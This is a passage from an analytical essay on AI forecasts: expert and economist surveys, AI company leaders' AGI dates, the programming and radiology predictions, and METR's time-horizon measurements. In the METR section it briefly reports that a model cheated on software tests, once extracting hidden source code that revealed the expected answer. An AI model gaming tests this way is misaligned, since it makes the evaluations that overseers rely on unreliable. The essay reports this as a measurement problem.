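AI Impacts' date of 2047 for machines doing every task has no such condition. LEAP's experts therefore gave a date about ten years later for a milestone that is easier in several ways. It excludes physical work, and AI can meet it while failing a tenth of the tasks and costing more than people do. LEAP's experts also answered two and a half years after AI Impacts' respondents, following a period of fast progress. The 90th-percentile standard and the inclusion of economists and policy researchers on the panel may each explain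 some of the difference. In AI Impacts' own results, the form of a question can move the date by 17 years, so the ten-year difference may not reflect any real disagreement.

The AGI question avoids one of the first wave's problems because forecasters give the probability of a majority, not a share of the panel. But a majority could still be wrong. The panelists might take years to recognise AGI, which would make the forecast dates too late. They might also announce it too early, and they would have many chances to do so before 2100. It isn't obvious which is more likely. It may also be impossible to score the forecast as written, because the institute has planned surveys only through 2028. Unless LEAP lasts for decades, there will be no panel to ask in 2050.

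### Forecasts of task length

Another question in the same survey was nearly out of date before the survey closed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a system can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Panelists' median forecasts for the record at the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

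On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert had expected the record to rise by 1.9 hours in a little over eight months, and it had risen by 1.6 hours in under three weeks. The forecast would now hold only if AI barely improved on this measure for the rest of the year. One large early rise doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because the record moves in jumps, whenever METR tests a new model.

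The experts gave even odds that AI would reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2030. The median superforecaster gave even odds by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Coding agents already finish many jobs of that length, so 2030 looks late, though their success rate may still be below 80%.

The programming score that beat the median expert's forecast for 2026, and matched the one for 2030, is weak evidence on its own because it came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, as a reader pointed out in a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But the institute had already found, in a September 2025 study, that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three other AI tests. It would therefore be reasonable to expect high test scores sooner than the panel forecast.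 The same correction may not apply to the panel's AGI dates, because its definition of AGI covers every non-physical occupation, including ones whose work nobody has turned into a test.

The institute's published highlights from the two waves that followed, in May to July 2026, give no new AGI dates.

### Why economists expect strong AI and modest growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public on whether the economy would grow much faster if AI could do most work as well as people. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents read three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people, which is a stricter condition on cost than LEAP's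 AGI definition sets. It counted whether or not anyone had adopted the technology.

| Scenario for 2030 | Freelance software jobs | Robots | Average economist's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of those that take a person a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | AI does almost all of those that take five days | Do the dishes as fast as people | 47% |
| Rapid | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers | Assist in any home or factory | 14% |

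In the rapid scenario, AI also surpasses all paralegals, customer service agents and clerical workers, who would include bookkeepers. The AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62% chance, and the economists gave them 61%.

Bouchard's criticism of the similar scenarios in LEAP also applies to these probabilities. Even the slow scenario assumes considerable progress, particularly in robotics, so someone who expects less has no lower option. People tend to avoid the ends of a scale, so the list may also have pushed some respondents toward "moderate". The study does avoid the confusion over the panel's opinions, because respondents gave their own probabilities. They gave rapid progress a 14% chance, well below LEAP's 23%. The difference is in the direction that titotal's arithmetic implies, although the two groups of respondents also differed.

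The median economist nevertheless forecast annual US growth of 2.5%. That is above the usual official and private forecasts of about 2%, but by much less than the scenarios might suggest. One reason is that the rapid scenario adds little to the average. The median economist expected growth of 3.5% in that scenario, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), and a 14% chance of one extra percentage point raises the average by only about 0.14 points.

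The 3.5% growth forecast itself is more surprising. Economists forecast it for a world in which machines beat people at most cognitive and physical tasks, yet the US grew faster than that over a decade as recently as the 1990s. Economists also expected 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 in this scenario, down from 62.6% in 2025. They attributed about half of the fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI.

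One reason they gave in their written explanations is that AI will raise productivity less wherever human labour is a bottleneck. Suppose a building firm spends half its hours on design and half on construction, and AI makes design instantaneous. The firm can then at most double its output, because each building still needs as many hours of construction. Some economists also expected shortages of chips and electricity, since power plants and data centres take years to build. Others pointed to an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars, or to the decades that passed before electricity and computers raised productivity. A few thought that very capable AI might shrink the economy, through social collapse or because many people would stop working.

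The bottleneck argument is convincing for the moderate scenario, where a lot of work still needs people. It is weaker for the rapid scenario, in which robots can work in any factory and AI can manage a business as well as a competent chief executive. Earlier technologies spread slowly partly because people had to reorganise their firms around them, and in this scenario AI could do much of the reorganising. Regulation, energy and construction time would still slow growth, but whether they would hold it to 3.5% is a guess. The economists' 80% ranges for growth in 2050 in the rapid scenario reflect this uncertainty, running from 1% to 7%. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs, which would raise productivity across the economy.

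Karger and colleagues could also test why people disagreed, because everyone had made forecasts for the same three scenarios. Differing views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy explained more of the disagreement about long-run outcomes than differing views about how quickly AI will improve. Growth forecasts mostly did not converge when everyone assumed the same level of AI capability, as they should have if disagreement about capability were the main cause.

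LEAP's panelists answered a similar question in the tenth wave, in June and July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would be at least 10%, a rate that some of the economists doubted any developed country could sustain.

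## Company leaders' forecasts, tested in programming and radiology

The heads of the leading AI companies expect human-level AI much sooner than the experts in either survey. Their most recent forecasts range from the end of 2026 to 2029, whereas the latest AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, and the median LEAP expert forecast AGI in 2050. Company leaders see new systems before anyone else, but they also want to sell products and persuade governments.

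None of the company leaders' latest forecasts has reached its deadline, but two older forecasts have. In 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code, and in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would soon outperform radiologists.

### The latest dates

| Leader | When he said it | By when | What AI will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | August 2026 | End of 2026 | Reach what he considers AGI |
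| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | February 2026 | February to August 2027 | Most tasks of professionals who work at a computer |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2026 | End of 2027, or 2028 | "Beat all fields" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | Possibly early 2028 | Nearly everything, better than people |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Everything the human brain can do |

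Altman expects OpenAI to have a system that he will consider AGI before the year ends, according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026). He gave that date in an interview with Heath (2026) for the *TIME* profile *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, thinks the company is about 80% of the way there, though there is no scale for measuring that progress.

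OpenAI still defines AGI by economically valuable work, but Altman cares most about whether a system can invent things. These standards differ, because a system might prove a new theorem and still be unable to close a company's books. Altman is also predicting his own judgment, so he can make the forecast come true by announcing that judgment.

In February, Sam Altman told a summit in New Delhi that OpenAI might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*. He suggested that future systems could outperform chief executives and leading scientists, but added "We could be wrong", according to CIOL's *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (2026).

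Hassabis, who recently moved from running Google DeepMind to chairing it, told *WSJ Magazine* in October that he expects AGI within two to three years (the profile also appeared in Mint as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*). By AGI, he means a system with all of the brain's cognitive abilities. He proposes a test that almost no human could pass, which is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

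In December 2025 Hassabis thought AGI could still be five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The far end of his range moved from 2035 to 2029 in ten months, though Kanchwala notes that news outlets disagree about some of his earlier figures. In April he listed what was still missing, including continuous learning, long-term planning and better memory, in a podcast covered by The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. Outsiders can check whether anyone has solved those problems.

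Amodei's forecast has hardly changed. At Davos in January 2025, he expected AI to be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, Kanchwala reports, which means by January 2028. A year later, he argued in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that powerful AI could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. That would also be January 2028.

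The AI he has in mind is a "country of geniuses in a data center". Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, explain this as millions of systems that equal the world's brightest people in virtually all cognitive fields, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human. A system could beat the median accountant, lawyer and programmer and still fall far short of this.

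Musk wrote on X that "AI will beat all fields by the end of next year or maybe 2028". Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* points out that it isn't clear what beating a field means. In another post, he made a narrower claim and predicted that AI will do digital work at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk's Bold Timeline*.

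In 2017 Musk expected AI to surpass people at everything between 2030 and 2040. In 2024 he said AI would be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025. In January 2026, with that deadline past, he moved the same milestone to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. Free Press Journal describes his timeline as shrinking, which is true only over the whole period since 2017.

Suleyman's forecast is the easiest to check because he named the occupations. In February he told the *Financial Times* that, for lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*.

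In June he said that AI would automate mundane tasks but would not take over white-collar jobs in the next 18 months. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*, treats this as a reversal, and Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, calls him the latest of several AI leaders to retreat. He retreated less than the headlines suggest. His February forecast was about tasks, and AI could do most of an accountant's tasks without replacing the accountant. He did give up the claim that AI would do "most, if not all" professional tasks, since only some of those tasks are mundane.

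These five forecasts all leave out cost, which HLMI includes. Suleyman's "fully automated" and OpenAI's "highly autonomous" imply little human help, but neither phrase makes clear whether a person may check the work. The forecasts also mostly exclude physical work. Amodei thinks it "possible, maybe even likely" that AI will eventually outperform people at physical work too, but he expects robots to improve gradually, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI surpassing humans at ‘almost everything’*. The leaders are therefore mostly predicting something easier than what AI Impacts asked about, which explains part of the gap between their dates and the researchers'.

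### What insiders know and what they gain

Company leaders have information that outsiders lack. For example, OpenAI's staff had presumably seen many demonstrations like the one a *TIME* journalist watched, in which 16 agents running on the company's unreleased Astra system divided up a research-level mathematics problem and assembled a possible proof.

The companies also know how their systems respond to more training. Amodei discussed this in February with Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Several companies had published results in which scores on mathematics contests rose with the logarithm of training time, and he said Anthropic saw the same pattern across a wide variety of tasks. If $T$ is the amount of training, the score is roughly

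$$s = a + b\,\log_{10} T$$

so every tenfold increase in training adds the same number of points, $b$. A pattern like this is a good reason to expect more progress. It is also a reason to expect progress to get more expensive, because ten more points might take ten times the training, and the next ten points a hundred times.

But this advantage doesn't extend to 2028. OpenAI released Astra within weeks of the *TIME* profile, so anyone could try it. With private access, company leaders can see roughly what the public will have in a few months. Beyond that they are extrapolating, which outsiders can also do. Amodei told Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two, though he would not have predicted how far ahead code would get. With an error of up to two years either way, his two-year forecast could come true at any time from the day he made it to 2030.

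If inside knowledge justified company leaders' much earlier dates, other people in the industry should give earlier dates too. LEAP found little sign that they do, although few of its panelists worked at the leading laboratories. Running an AI laboratory also doesn't give anyone special insight into how accountants or radiologists spend their days, and a forecast about their work depends on that as much as on AI.

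Company leaders have a financial motive for making these forecasts. In early 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking another $100 billion from investors at a valuation of $830 billion, about 60 times its revenue for the previous year, according to Forbes India's *Sam Altman*. Investors would pay that only if they expected the company's products to become far more useful. Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI, so he wouldn't profit from a higher valuation as most chief executives would, but he needs the money to build data centres. Suleyman predicted that AI would do most office work, and his company, Microsoft, sells an AI assistant for it.

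Like the commercial motive, the wish to warn the public gives leaders a reason to name early dates, since a warning about 2028 gets more attention than one about 2045. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. In September Amodei called the pace of progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026), which suggests that selling more AI is not his only aim.

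The leaders sometimes play AI down. In the April podcast, Hassabis called it "a bit overhyped" for the coming year. They may even have an incentive to understate job losses, because few customers or voters want to hear that AI will put them out of work. A leader who wanted to please everyone would predict that AI will soon do most of the work and that hardly anyone will lose their job. Suleyman's two statements together come close to this. The position is convenient but could still be correct, at least for a while.

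Past forecasts help show how much weight the new ones deserve. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had come due by September. Four of the five were wrong, including one each from Amodei, Musk and Altman. Altman had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fifth came from outside the companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about AI risk, correctly bet that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

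The company leaders were wrong in all three forecasts, which is a bad record, but the ledger's editors look for the most attention-grabbing predictions, and those are probably less accurate than average. Some of the verdicts also depend heavily on what the editors decided to count, as the forecasts for programming and radiology show.

### Programming: AI writing 90% of the code

In March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. The deadlines were therefore September 2025 and March 2026.

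In the same answer, he said that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, settle the overall design and judge whether it was secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive as long as some of this work remained for them, but he expected AI to take it over eventually.

AI Forecast Ledger marks Amodei's forecast as missed, but he disagrees. In October 2025 he said that AI was already writing 90% of the code inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. Both could be right, because Amodei was describing a few unusually keen users of AI, while most people took his forecast to mean all code everywhere.

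AI's share of code outside Amodei's company was much lower when he spoke. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions that American programmers published on GitHub at the end of 2024. For AI to write 90% of all code by September 2025, that share would have had to triple in nine months, and other countries would have had to catch up with the United States. Coding agents have spread since, so the share is surely higher now, but I think it is fairer to say the forecast missed, because its original wording didn't limit it to his own company. Amodei seems to have been right that AI would write more of the code, but he set the date too early.

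AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), an article in Decrypt. But only about 12% of the changes to that code went through without a person steering the AI or contributing something. Coverage is probably higher than 12%, because a change that a person steered can still count as covered, but it could be far below the share of code that AI writes.

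The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much work it has taken over, for two reasons. The first is that AI's share can rise without AI replacing any human work. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines a week by hand. If it keeps doing so and also has AI produce 9,000 lines that nobody would otherwise have written, AI's share is 90%, even though the programmers write as much as before.

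The other reason is that programmers do much more than write code. Suppose a programmer spends 12 of her 40 hours writing code, and the rest finding out what customers need, testing, reviewing colleagues' changes and finding bugs. If AI writes 90% of her code, it saves her at most 10.8 hours, or 27% of her week, and she then spends some of those hours checking what the AI wrote. AI can also help with testing and finding bugs, but the 90% figure doesn't include that.

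Two studies from 2026 measured changes in programmers' output. One of them, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer doubled. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually check before accepting. The share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the extra code does not seem to have been noticeably worse.

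This is good evidence that AI can greatly increase the amount of code people submit, but weaker evidence that they got twice as much done, because staff whose managers order them to double a number can split one large change into two. The count of reversals also leaves out faults that nobody noticed or thought serious enough to undo.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied how AI affected both coding activity and the software that people release and use. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Where coding rose by 180%, each release involved more than twice as much coding as before.

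The teams probably still had to test the programs, agree on what to release and find users, and AI had sped up those steps by much less. The study by He and colleagues is consistent with this, since a pull request comes well before a release. Some of the extra code may instead have made each release better, which a count of releases would not show. But then more people should have wanted the software, and there is little sign of that in the downloads.

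Amodei's forecast was therefore nearly right about who would write the code, at least in companies like his, but it gave little indication of how much more useful software there would be. He drew a similar distinction in October 2025, when he said that a company where AI writes 90% of the code may need just as many software engineers as before, because each can do more with the remaining 10%.

### Radiology: "stop training radiologists now"

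Hinton, one of the inventors of modern deep learning, was working part-time at Google in 2016 when he said that people should "stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years.

The advice was bad. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so someone who began in 2016 would have joined a growing profession in 2021, when Hinton expected AI to have overtaken radiologists. The number of radiologists in the United States rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, according to Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute figures cited by AI Forecast Ledger. The institute projects that the supply will grow by another 25.7% between 2023 and 2055, and that the current shortage will continue.

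Radiologists' pay has grown too. In the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025, Deena Mousa put the average American radiologist's income at $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015 without adjusting for inflation.

Hinton forecast that AI would become better than radiologists at reading scans. He didn't say how many radiologists there would be, though his advice implied that the world would need fewer of them. The ledger counts his forecast as a failure because AI did not displace radiologists, but judging the forecast requires looking at how well AI reads scans.

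Amodei thinks Hinton was right about that. "AI has gotten better than radiologists at doing scans," he said in February 2026, while pointing out that there aren't fewer radiologists. This is true of some kinds of scan, but the evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. Most of the tools that American regulators have approved look for a single problem, such as a stroke or a nodule in the lung, as Mousa explains. A radiologist who reads a chest scan has to notice anything that might be wrong. A hospital would need dozens of these tools to check for the same problems, and they often do worse on scans from hospitals whose images were not in their training data.

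Some of the best evidence on AI in radiology comes from breast screening. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on a trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. For half of the women, an AI system first scored the mammograms for risk and marked suspicious areas. Only the riskiest mammograms went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. In this group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than in the group without AI.

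This is an impressive result, and it saves radiologists a great deal of time. AI took over most of the second readings, but a radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial showed that radiologists work better and faster with AI. It wasn't designed to test whether AI could do the whole job alone, so it doesn't show whether AI is better than a radiologist.

Even if AI could read every scan perfectly, it would not do everything a radiologist does. Mousa cites a 2012 study of radiologists at three Vancouver hospitals, who spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervised scans, advised other doctors and taught trainees, which Hinton's forecast did not cover. The study predates modern AI, so it can't show how AI has changed the job.

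Amodei says radiologists are still employed because they now mostly walk patients through their scans, since "the most highly technical part of the job has gone away". This doesn't fit the evidence well, because radiologists in the Swedish trial still read the mammograms, and radiologists generally talk to other doctors far more than to patients. A better explanation is that AI does part of the reading, people do the rest of the job, and demand for scans has kept growing. When radiologists are in short supply, faster reading also helps them get through more scans.

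Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had been thinking only about analysing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That describes his forecast fairly but understates the error in his advice. He told people to stop training for an occupation because of what he expected to happen to one of its tasks, which would have been bad advice even if the forecast had come true on time. If medical schools had followed it, the shortage of radiologists would now be much worse.

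### From a task to an occupation

In both programming and radiology, AI took over part of the work and people were still needed for the rest, so neither case shows that jobs are safe. A system that did everything a radiologist does, as well and as cheaply, would leave no work that needed a person. Amodei's "country of geniuses" would be close to that for work done at a computer. The history of radiology is therefore weak evidence against his forecast for 2028, though it is a reason not to assume that a job will soon disappear once AI can do its hardest part. Amodei himself said that radiology's experience might not hold everywhere and that AI could move quickly into areas it hasn't yet reached.

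He has also forecast that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within one to five years, according to The Decoder. For this to happen, AI would have to do enough of the work that employers need far fewer beginners, and employers would have to choose not to give those beginners other work. The programming studies are relevant to the first condition but provide very little evidence about the second.

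Of the forecasts that cover a clear set of tasks, Suleyman's will come due first, between February and August 2027. Accountancy would be a good place to check it, because someone could list accountants' tasks, decide in advance what counts as fully automated, and test how many AI can do without a person redoing the work. If AI could do 60% of them and firms still employed as many accountants as they do today, his forecast would be correct, but anyone who had read it as a prediction about accountants' jobs would probably mark it as missed.

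## Extending measured trends: task length and worker ratings

Survey respondents and company leaders give dates but rarely show how they reached them. Another way to forecast is to measure what AI systems can do now, compare it with what older systems could do, and assume that progress continues at the same rate. Anyone can check the arithmetic and dispute the assumptions.

METR has measurements of this kind for software tasks, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have them for written tasks from most occupations. Both groups find fast progress, but they disagree about whether AI masters short tasks before long ones. For a task of a given length, this disagreement can move the forecast date by years.

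### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the task as fast as they can, then averages the times of those who succeed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. When METR has no reliable time for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

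The AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the decline:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $p(t)$ is the AI's chance of success, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. When $t = h$, the chance is exactly one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is

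$$h_{80} = h \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If $\beta$ is 0.5, it is only a sixteenth.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, and an AI system usually finishes them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the odds on any single task can be very different. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one.

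The human in this comparison is a skilled contractor who has never seen the project before. METR thinks an expert who already knew the project would probably take less time. The AI has to pass an automatic quality check unaided.

### The trend and its latest figures

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for some well-known models.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
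|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, and every 130.8 days since 2023. METR later corrected a statistical mistake, which changed the post-2023 figure to about 129 days, with a plausible range of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026).

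METR's estimates have become less precise as models have become able to do longer tasks. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached a task length of at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026, but only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Even for Opus 4.6, the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours.

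Cheating makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. METR doesn't consider any of the three a sound measurement.

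Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of statistical method. In a March review of its own analysis, METR (2026) found that if Opus 4.6 had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. This is because a few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon would have almost doubled, to over two hours. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published would also have cut the 50% horizon, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of machine-learning problems.

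*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds much longer tasks and some that require more judgment. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on some other abilities was still exponential.

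### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon is now $h$, doubles every $d$ days, and has to reach a target $H$, the wait is

$$t = d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{H}{h}\right)$$

The logarithm gives the number of doublings still needed. If the target is a month of full-time work, or about 160 hours, a 16-hour horizon has to grow tenfold, which takes 3.32 doublings. That would take 435 days at 131 days per doubling, or 653 days at 197. The table counts from May 2026, when METR published its figures for Mythos, and includes the same calculation for the model's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

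| Success rate on month-long tasks | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 197 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| 80% | May 2028 | May 2029 |

The two doubling times come from the same data and differ only in the year the trend starts, but choosing one over the other shifts the forecast date by seven months in the first row and a year in the second. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shifts the date even more, and 80% is still a low standard for work that nobody checks.

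The starting horizon matters less than its wide range suggests, because the formula uses its logarithm. Still, the two ends of the range for Opus 4.6 would give dates 16 months apart at the faster pace. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how errors in the human times would affect the results. A consistent error of a plausible size could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, which would shift the date by about five months at the faster pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The slope could be wrong if METR tended to give harder tasks to more capable people, which would make the longest tasks look shorter than they are, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

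The formula also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that it isn't quite true. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of that easy range lies between the horizons of GPT-4 and o1, so some of the growth since 2023 came from these easier doublings. But growth didn't slow down afterwards. From o1 to Opus 4.6, the horizon went from 40 minutes to 12 hours in 14 months, doubling about every 100 days, so the easy range isn't a good reason to prefer the slower doubling time.

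### Do METR's tasks resemble real work?

METR chose self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success so it could compare people and AI fairly and score thousands of attempts. Lee points out that office work often depends on other people, the goal can change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. METR makes the same point and says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

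METR's original 2025 study rated tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make them more like difficult real-world work. No model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which argues that this should have been the headline result. Those models are now old, so the 30% figure is out of date, but the gap between tidy and messy tasks may remain. In the Remote Labor Index, which uses whole freelance projects, the time a project took a person poorly predicted whether AI could do it.

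OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides better evidence from inside an AI company. It estimates how often coding agents completed tasks for the company's researchers on their own.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of task mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 35% at launching them.

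These four rates allow a very rough comparison with METR. Fitting METR's curve to them, using the middle of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. These horizons are much shorter than METR's, but they doubled about every five months, a rate between METR's two estimates. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach month-long tasks in May 2029, compared with July 2027 or February 2028 using METR's figures.

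By the same calculation, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. This estimate extends the curve well beyond the data, to tasks much shorter than two hours, but it fits Naam's finding in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's trend predict. He concludes that such extensions are badly misleading about real work. That seems right for work that has to be reliable. For work where an agent can fail half the time and a person can easily spot the failures, METR's growth rate still looks reasonable, even though its horizons are too long.

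### How workers rated AI's answers

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, studied a much wider range of work. They started with 18,786 tasks from O\*NET and used GPT-4 to select those where a language model might save a worker at least 10% of the time. That left 11,768 tasks, or 62.6%. GPT-5 then turned these into specific assignments of about 150 words, each containing all the information needed to answer it. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 assignments.

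The researchers collected answers from 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Each assignment went to one worker with at least six months' experience in the occupation, who confirmed it was realistic and rated five models' answers without being told AI had written them. Workers scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a hypothetical manager would see it. A score of 4 to 6 means the answer is useful but needs editing. A 7 means the manager could use it as it is ("minimally sufficient"), an 8 means it matches an average worker's answer, and a 9 means it is better than that.

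| Standard | Success across all models | Projected success by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient (7 or more) | 60% | 88–97% |
| Average worker (8 or more) | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than average (9) | 27% | 78–91% |

The middle column includes small and old models, so it understates what the best models could do. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models produced a minimally sufficient answer about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

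The projection for 2030 assumes that the odds of success keep improving at the same rate. Among leading models, the odds were about 1.5 times higher for each later year of release. A typical task had a success rate of 56.6% in mid-2024, or odds of 1.3 to 1. After five and a half more years, the odds would be about 12.5 to 1, or a success rate of 93%. The projected rate is nearer 88% for longer tasks, which start lower, and nearer 97% for short ones.

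Success rates measured this way rise more slowly as they approach 100%. Going from 98% to 99% requires about doubling the odds of success, compared with multiplying them by 1.5 to go from 50% to 60%. Mertens and colleagues therefore don't expect near-perfect success at the standard of an average worker until about 2035, and they call that date much less certain.

### Crashing waves and rising tides

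The study's title describes two ways AI could take over work. In a "crashing wave", AI does short tasks reliably but still fails at long ones, and each improvement lets it do somewhat longer tasks. A worker whose tasks take a day might see AI fail at nearly all of them, then succeed at most of them soon afterwards. In a "rising tide", AI is only slightly worse at long tasks than at short ones, and it gradually improves at tasks of all lengths.

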